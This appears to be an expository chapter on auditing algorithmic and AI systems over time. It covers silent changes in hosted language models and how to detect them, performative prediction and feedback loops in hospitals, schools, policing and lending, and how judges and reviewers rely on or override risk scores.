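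*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for systems with many changing parts. The tester runs a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions and calculates the drift, which is the share of requests that end in a different outcome. If 12 of 200 stored applications get a different decision, the drift is 6%. This measures change across the whole system, but not whether the new decisions are better. It also misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

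When auditors use a hosted model to grade answers, that model can also change without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation results, includes a drift check partly for this reason.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in hosted models. The researchers gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and found large differences. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%.

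Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes". The March version tended to say "yes" whatever the number, and the June version tended to say "no". In a coding test, the researchers counted the June version's code as not directly runnable because it had formatting marks around it. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions, partly because the June version was worse at following the instruction to reason step by step.

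The criticism matters for judging whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to an auditor, whose conclusion is usually about behaviour. If a company's software ran the model's code automatically, a few formatting marks would have caused a real failure. But as Chauvin and colleagues note, the two versions were openly different, so the study isn't evidence of a silent change.

### The same audit a year later

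In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a fairness audit of a hosted model still holds after a year. The models acted as investors. They read a start-up pitch and decided whether to fund it and with how much money, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 requests in total.

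Of the four models in the original audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. The prompts were identical, but the pattern of bias had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Across all nine effects together, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005). No single effect was significant in the stricter analysis, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for testing nine effects. There is therefore good evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence about which biases did. The 2025 records don't show which model answered, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

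Part of the original finding lasted, as every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs on the main pitch. But the bias could take a different form in a new model. With DeepSeek's 2025 model, funded founders from elite universities received about €30,400 more than other funded founders, and with its successor only about €9,400 more. Over the same period, the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, which an auditor who looked only at the amounts would miss and so report an improvement.

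Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini examined the public documents of five model providers and one hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months' notice for models of the kind in the audit, but each gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

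### Detecting a silent change

Customers can test for changes themselves. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues designed a cheap test, called B3IT, that uses only the model's answers. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At the lowest randomness setting, it should always choose the token with the highest score. For some prompts, though, two possible first tokens are practically tied for the highest score, and the one the model chooses varies between requests. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always chooses the same one.

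The tester first sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps five whose answers vary. The tester then records 50 answers to each of the five as a reference. To check the model later, the tester sends each of these prompts three more times and compares the new answers with the reference.

The researchers calculated error rates for a simple version of the test, which raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the tester has n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones. A false alarm can happen only if one set contains just one of the tokens by chance, which has a probability of at most 2 × (1/2)ⁿ¹ + 2 × (1/2)ⁿ². With 50 reference answers, this limit is about 0.2% for ten new answers and 25% for three. If the model has changed and now always gives one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50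 reference answers were that token too, and the chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion.

Three new answers to one prompt would therefore cause far too many false alarms. The researchers instead averaged the differences over five prompts. They tried this test on nine open models, altered by small amounts of extra training, by deleting weights or by adding noise. Given a changed and an unchanged model, the test gave the changed one a higher score about 90% of the time. The next-best method that used only the model's answers did so 61% of the time at a similar cost. Error rates depend on how large a difference the tester requires before raising an alarm, so these figures don't measure them.

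The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog in which the hosting company Together AI announced it was sending requests for one model to an entirely different one. The team couldn't confirm most of the others, so nobody knows the test's error rate on real services. The method also doesn't work everywhere, since a wider search found suitable prompts for only 78% of 131 services.

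The group's 2025 study used a different test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace revealed these probabilities. The researchers checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. Almost all were in models with openly published weights, where customers might expect stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

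Comparing a service's answers with its past answers can't show whether it was running the advertised model at the start. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service with an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On two sets of test questions, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also try to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

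An alarm from any of these tests shows that a model's output has changed, not that the model has become less fair. A small change to the weights may leave the impact ratio where it was. The tests can also miss a fall in the ratio. If the employer with the school-leavers had run B3IT every hour, it would have found no change in the model while the impact ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.65. To catch that change, the employer would have had to count who was applying.

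## What if the system changes the outcomes it is judged by?

The employer's impact ratio changed because its advertising brought in school-leavers, a cause outside the model. But a model's own predictions can also change what happens. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the outcomes or population they are about. The traffic prediction is *self-defeating* because it makes itself less accurate, and the video prediction is *self-fulfilling*.

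In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast published with authority would alter the economy it described, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Predictions that alter the outcomes they predict are called performative, and they can cause both kinds of change from the previous section. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A triage system may alter which patients arrive, which is distribution shift. A model that predicts readmissions may prompt follow-up care that prevents them, which is concept drift.

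### A helpful model that looks worse

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would fall seriously ill without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who would fall ill. Doctors give the extra treatment to everyone the model flags, and it prevents serious illness in 30 of the 60.

| | If nobody acts on the flags | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
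| Flagged patients who fall ill | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| All patients who fall ill | 100 | 70 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged patients who fall ill. *Sensitivity*, another name for the true-positive rate, is the share of ill patients the model had flagged. An auditor who calculated only these two measures would conclude the model had become much worse, although 30 fewer patients fell ill. If the treatment had kept all 60 from falling ill, both measures would have been zero.

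Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that doctors may stop trusting such a model and stop using it even though it works. Retraining can also do damage, because a model retrained on the new records would learn that these patients have a 30% risk. If the hospital treats only patients whose risk is above 40%, doctors would stop treating this group, and 60% of them would again fall ill.

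Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, a fall in accuracy may be a sign of success. It may also mean that the patients have changed or the software has a fault, so the auditor also needs the total number of illnesses and an estimate of what that total would have been without the model.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

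The opposite case is more dangerous because the usual accuracy measures don't reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months, and treats only patients with good predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor predictions, so they lose the treatment. But they are the patients it would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

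Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. The model's *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the 20 additional deaths are all among patients the model predicted would do poorly.

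Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling prophecy. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. This patient and others like them die without it, and after the model is retrained on those deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

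*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a self-fulfilling prophecy does not always change the outcome. Doctors may withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, when the patient would have died even with treatment. If they also withdraw it from a patient whom it would have saved, the two patients' records can look the same, so nobody learns which prediction was right.

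A change in AUC therefore means little unless the auditor knows how doctors chose whom to treat before and after the hospital introduced the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple setting:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
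| Only low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Only high-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Only high-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the hospital that treated flagged patients in the bottom row. The table holds only if the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either all patients or none, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few real hospitals meet these conditions, but the table is still a good reason not to withdraw a model just because its accuracy has dropped. The researchers think it also offers a new way to interpret findings such as the poor external test results of Epic's sepsis model.

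### What an audit on old data measures

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its usual mathematical form. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss, or average error, on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

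Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong the model is about it. In ordinary machine learning the distribution of Z is fixed and only the error depends on θ, but here the distribution depends on θ too.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can also be applied to pupils. Suppose half the pupils in a district attend school regularly and half don't. Before a model is introduced, 70% of the regular attenders and 30% of the others pass their exams. A model then predicts each group's chance of passing. Teachers encourage pupils with high predictions and give up on those with low ones, so the group's pass rate moves 2 points up for every 10 points its prediction is above 50%, and 2 points down for every 10 points below.

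| Model | Predicted pass rates | Pass rates once teachers use it | Error on old data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on old data | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The errors are average squared errors. If the district trains a model on the old data and keeps retraining it, the predictions go from 70% to 74% to 74.8% and settle at 75%. A model is *performatively stable* when it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. A model is *performatively optimal* when no other model would have a lower error in use. In this example the optimal model exaggerates, which lowers its error because its predictions push the groups further apart and extreme outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers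 only to error, and the optimal model is the worst of the three for the pupils who attend irregularly.

An auditor who tested the three models on old data would rank them in exactly the wrong order. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by splitting performative risk into two parts. With φ standing for whatever model was in use when the data were collected:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

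They call reducing the first part *learning* and reducing the part in brackets *steering*. For the top row of the table, the sum is 0.210 − 0.016 = 0.194. An audit on old data estimates the 0.210. More old data would make that estimate more precise but would not measure the steering.

Testing on new data solves only part of the problem. In a district that uses the stable model, predictions match results and retraining changes nothing, so an auditor finds no reason in the data to doubt the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it causes, across many kinds of case, while having the highest possible performative risk. Calibration can also mislead auditors who treat it as a mark of quality. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues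 study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment made no difference.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data distribution responds to a change in the model, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β how sensitive the slope of the error is to changes in the data. If people respond too strongly, retraining can cycle between models. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it. Retrained on that traffic, the app predicts a busy road, so drivers avoid it, and the next retraining leads the app to predict a clear road again. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution,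 so it leaves out changes with other causes, such as pandemics and advertising campaigns.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for this problem, where the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Besides its normal lending, Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Among 39,579 normally accepted loans, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind. Among the loans approved at random, 66% went bad.

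However, the two figures can't come from the same pool of applicants. Monedo rejected 18,047 applications in the main data, and even if all of them would have gone bad, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The random sample must also differ in some other way, perhaps because it comes from another period, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

The researchers also found that evaluating on accepted loans alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Their own method, which fills in the missing outcomes many times over using prior estimates of each rejected applicant's risk, was off by about 0.01, but it depends on those estimates being reasonable. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones did no better overall than ignoring the rejected ones.

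Police records have a similar gap, because patrols find crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models what happens when a police force sends patrols where it has recorded the most crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the force has recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. If it divides patrols 60 to 40, they will find new incidents in about the same ratio, which seems to confirm the old records. In the model, if one district has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols grows until it gets nearly all of them.

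Ensign and colleagues proposed counting an incident for less when a patrol was more likely to be there to find it. Dividing each district's count by its chance of a patrol, 60 by 0.6 and 40 by 0.4, gives 100 for both. This works only while the police still visit both districts. The model also leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may prevent crime, in which case sending them where high crime is predicted would prevent some of the predicted crime.

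Fairness rules can also have effects that appear only after the audit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models lending in which borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. To equalise approval rates between two groups, a lender approves 100 more people from the poorer group. If 80 of them repay, the average score of the 100 rises by 30 points, but if only 60 repay, it falls by 15. An auditor who compared approval rates on the day of the decisions would pass the lender in both cases.

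Liu and colleagues looked only one round of lending ahead and found that common fairness rules could raise a group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on the circumstances. A lender without a fairness rule can also do harm, because people it refuses can't build a repayment record. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) treats these delayed effects as a case of performative prediction, since the lender's rule changes the population it will later be applied to.

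### How large are the effects?

Much of this research is theory or simulation. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected drift caused by a model's predictions, so they had to build artificial ones. A few field studies have measured how predictions affect outcomes, but their results vary a lot.

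The most thorough study is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). It analysed nearly a decade of data from a state system that gave pupils in grades 5 to 8 a score for their chance of finishing high school on time. The system ranked pupils well. Almost 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. To test whether the label itself had any effect, the study compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who should be nearly identical except for the label. It estimated that being in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating by about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect may be zero.

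Two randomised trials of similar systems also found little effect. In the larger trial, which covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not.

If the effect in Wisconsin really was small, the system's accuracy figures were barely distorted, but the system also did little to help pupils. Nobody can tell why the effect was small. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically collected data on what the schools did. Schools may have ignored the labels or offered help that didn't work.

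Online platforms can have larger effects, because they act on their own predictions immediately. *Performative Power* (2022) uses figures from Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam's study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view to a baseline of about 0.023, an increase of 21%. A platform that predicts which advert people will click and puts it first therefore makes its prediction look more accurate than it was.

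### Changing people and learning from them

Organisations often try a model on a small group before launching it widely. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much organisations can learn from such a trial if the people in it react to the predictions. Suppose an employment agency tests a model in Bavaria and offers job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, the Bavarian records no longer resemble those of job seekers elsewhere.

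The paper proves upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in the trial. The limits grow with m/n, the share of people in the trial whose data change in response to the predictions. So the more people the agency helps during the trial, the less it can guarantee about the model elsewhere. In the worst case, outcomes in the trial change to match the predictions, while everyone else's outcomes go against them.

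German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate this. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. With 95% confidence, the model's average error in the population would exceed its error in the trial by no more than 0.30. Ordinary sampling accounted for only 0.01 of that margin, and the other 0.29 came from the 3% who changed. Giving every person a 50% chance would produce an error of about 0.69 on the same scale, so a margin of 0.30 is wide.

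This guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual difference may be much smaller. The data also contained no historical predictions, so the 1,816 changes may have had nothing to do with a model. The researchers call the exercise a mere illustration.

Trials of this kind can still be informative. The paper shows that each round of retraining on altered data weakens the guarantee for the model but also provides evidence of how strongly people react. It recommends deploying the original model in the wider population and using the later rounds to estimate the reaction. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to calculate confidence intervals when predictions influence their own target.

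### Separating the model's accuracy from its effects

An auditor of the hospital would want to know how accurate the model would be if nobody acted on its predictions, and how many illnesses it prevents. The auditor can't determine either from the hospital's records when doctors treat every flagged patient.

*Silent running* can measure the model's accuracy. The model scores every patient, but nobody sees the scores until the outcomes are known. In the example, the auditor would find the true 60% precision and 60% sensitivity, provided that care during the test is typical of care without the model. The ethical problem is that the hospital withholds warnings, which is easier to defend before anyone knows whether they help. Silent running can't show what doctors would do with the scores. It is also less useful for testing an updated model while an older version is in use, because the older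 version already affects the outcomes.

A *randomised holdout* measures the effect of the flags. The hospital withholds the flags for a few randomly chosen patients the model would flag, and doctors treat those patients as they would have without the model. If it did this for 20 of the 100, about 12 of the 20 (60%) would fall ill, compared with 24 of the other 80 (30%), so the auditor could see that the flags halve the risk. Withholding the flags would lead to about six extra illnesses, and the estimate would still be rough, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Monedo's random approvals did the reverse, lending to people it would normally have refused. About 1,300 of those loans went bad, at a cost to the lender and presumably to many of the borrowers.

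Holdouts also rely on the two groups not affecting each other. A doctor who has learned from the flags which symptoms matter may start to treat unflagged patients differently. Researchers can avoid this with a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which whole wards or hospitals either get the model or don't. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy, and warn that before-and-after comparisons mix the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. Balcarcel and colleagues agree in principle but point out that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

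In a *staggered rollout*, every hospital eventually gets the model, but in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This is often easier to accept than a permanent holdout, although patients at the last hospitals still have to wait. The analysis has to separate the model's effect from trends over time, and the comparison is biased if staff who move between hospitals bring new habits to those still waiting. Once the last hospital has the model, no comparison group is left, so a later audit can't repeat the measurement.

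*Causal modelling* uses existing records to estimate what would happen to each patient with and without treatment, adjusting for differences between patients who received it and those who didn't. Nobody has to go without a warning. But the method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and Balcarcel and colleagues caution that this may not be true. If doctors treat patients who look unwell but don't record how they look, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. The method also needs some variation in who gets treated. If doctors treat every flagged patient and nobody else, the records will contain no flagged patients who went untreated.

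Causal models of deployment rely on further assumptions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), for example, assumes that a model affects people's outcomes only through the prediction each person receives and doesn't change their characteristics. That is plausible for a hidden medical score but less so for a credit score that applicants try to improve.

Some proposals for handling this feedback sacrifice accuracy or data. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose replacing some of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern, switching the pattern at intervals, and checking whether the kinds of cases that arrive change with it. In their simulations, the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. It might suit a spam filter, but a bank or hospital could hardly justify giving people deliberately arbitrary predictions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*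 suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which leaves models with less data to learn from.

The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do. A video site can pick a few recommendations at random with little harm to anyone, but a hospital can't reasonably withhold a treatment known to work. For most high-stakes systems, a sensible plan is to run the model before launch without showing staff its predictions, then introduce it to users in random order. Both steps have to happen before everyone has the system, so an auditor who arrives later depends on what the deployer did and recorded at the time. At a minimum, the deployer should log each prediction, the action staff took and the outcome.

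## How do the people who use a system change what it does?

In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so the same model can produce different outcomes depending on who uses it. Logs of staff actions often show departures from what the system recommended. Much of the best evidence comes from American courts, where some judges have had risk scores since the 1970s.

### One recommendation, many judges

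After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money bail to get out of jail before trial. From March 2011, the state's risk tool asked twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant already had a case pending. It added up points for the answers and labelled the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases in the preceding months had fallen into those two levels, but judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

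The law added a recommendation without changing how the tool calculated risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to estimate the recommendation's own effect. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who did not have to post money rose by about half, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Part of the rise came from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Without that part, the increase was 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. Albright explains that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability, because some of the blame goes to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

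Some judges followed the recommendations more than others. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), estimated that the change raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendations less. When Albright allowed each judge's response to differ, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The 2025 version no longer lists this comparison among its findings, so the result is best treated as provisional. But an auditor who examined only the tool could not have found such a gap, because everyone with the same score got the same recommendation.

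Judges may also have aims that a tool ignores. In the early 2000s, Virginia began to give judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders on either side of the cutoff. Those who just qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

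Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. An auditor who assumed full compliance would have overstated the harm to young people almost fourfold. The auditor would also have missed that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which helped widen racial disparities in the courts where the tool had most influence.

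### How people weigh advice

Court records show what a judge decided with a score, but not what the judge would have decided in the same case without it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, compared the two in an online experiment with 554 members of the public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or commit a crime before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence:

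I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here r is the tool's prediction, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. If the tool predicts 50%, and the average estimate is 30% without the prediction and 40% with it, the influence is 10/20, or 0.5, meaning that the prediction moved the average estimate halfway towards 50%.

The predictions of participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score itself, and more confident participants tended to do worse. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. If people moved halfway toward the score for a white defendant, they would move about 63% of the way for a Black defendant. This disparity arose when people who could see the defendant's race interpreted the score. The model did not use race, so an auditor who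 changed only the race on a profile would have found no difference in the score.

These participants were not judges, and similar experiments have produced different results. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), members of the public did not anchor on the tool's predictions. That study also found that real judges' decisions depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of rearrest, which is another reason not to assume that judges would behave like the participants.

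Relying too heavily on a system is called *automation bias*. Green and Chen describe two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, people fail to notice that the system is wrong. A recruiter who never opens applications that scored below 70 will miss the good candidates among them. In a commission error, people follow the system without considering evidence against it, such as by inviting a high scorer whose CV shows that they lack a required licence. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's.

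### Good and bad overriding

A reviewer who often overrules a system may be making its decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Because the courts assign cases to judges almost at random, the study could estimate how many defendants would have missed court or committed new offences if the tool had released the same share of people as each judge. When they overrode the tool, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance.

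The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

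"Worse" has a clear meaning here because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Virginia's judges, however, could properly consider a defendant's youth, so an override that looked like a prediction error might have been a defensible sentence. An auditor has to know what the reviewer is allowed to consider before counting overrides as mistakes.

Overriding a system can also reduce bias. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a child-welfare tool that caseworkers followed selectively, which offset some of its racial bias. Audits of the tool alone had overstated the bias in their decisions.

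### Reliance changes over time

In Virginia, judges appeared to use the risk score less as the years passed. Green and Chen describe an earlier study of the Kentucky law, in which release without money bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. That study measured releases, while Albright measured bail decisions, so the two effect sizes are not directly comparable.

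Incentives can quickly change how much people rely on a system's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that, just before a vote, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Audits a few months apart could therefore reach different conclusions about the same courts, even with the same tool and similar defendants.

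All of these tools produced a score or a risk level. A language model that gives fluent reasons for its recommendation may persuade people more, or it may give them more to check. The court studies cannot show which happens, so an auditor of a newer system has to measure how that system's users respond.

### What would show that human oversight works?

Organisations keep a person in charge partly because they hope that person will catch the system's mistakes. An auditor can confirm from a staff list that a reviewer exists, and from a policy that the reviewer may overrule the system. The bail judges would have passed both checks, but most of them made the tool's results worse.

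A better test is to plant mistakes. Suppose the supermarket's auditor gives three recruiters a set of 200 stored applications with the tool's recommendations, and has deliberately made 20 of those recommendations wrong.

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 4 | 18 | 0 |
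| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 36 | 20 |

A and B have the same override rate, 10%, but A removes most of the mistakes. B does only as well as someone who overrode 20 applications at random, and leaves more wrong decisions than C, who approves everything. An auditor who saw only the override rates could therefore identify C as a possible problem but could not tell A from B.

Twenty planted mistakes are too few to support a firm conclusion about one recruiter, because catching 16 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Recruiters may try harder if they know which applications are part of the test, so auditors can mix the planted cases into ordinary work, as long as someone removes them before they affect an applicant. Auditors can also study real faults, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*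 (2020) did by examining decisions that people made with erroneous scores.

Override rates are still worth recording, especially when they are extreme or change suddenly. *Judging Risk* reports that in a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. At that rate, the recommendations poorly predict what will happen to a defendant.

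Spending very little time on each case is another warning sign. In the 2021 experiment where participants did not anchor on the score, they assessed most cases in under 10 seconds. A recruiter who approves 200 applications in an hour averages 18 seconds on each, which is probably too little to read a CV and question the score. But obvious cases take less time than difficult ones, so speed alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is accurate, though it is a reason to test them.

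### Testing the algorithm and its users together

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) propose a method, the *sociotechnical audit*, that tests an algorithm's outputs and also varies what people see to observe how they respond. They tried it on targeted advertising, to test the assumption that adverts work better on the people they target.

The two-week study was completed by 244 people, using a browser extension that collected more than 500,000 adverts. In the first week, the extension only recorded the adverts each person saw. In the second, it paired participants at random and replaced each person's adverts with those meant for their partner. Each set of replacements had been received by a real person, so the swap disrupted the targeting but kept the adverts realistic.

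In the first week, the algorithm audit, participants rated their interest in their own adverts at 3.89 out of 7, close to neutral. They recognised about 41% of the adverts they had seen and clicked on 0.057% of those they viewed. In the user audit, participants responded better to their own adverts than to their partners' on every measure, as the industry assumes. But after a week of seeing their partners' adverts, they responded to them more favourably than before, and their interest in their own fell slightly. Some of the apparent benefit of targeting may therefore come from repetition. An algorithm audit could not have found this, because people's tastes changed in response to what they saw.

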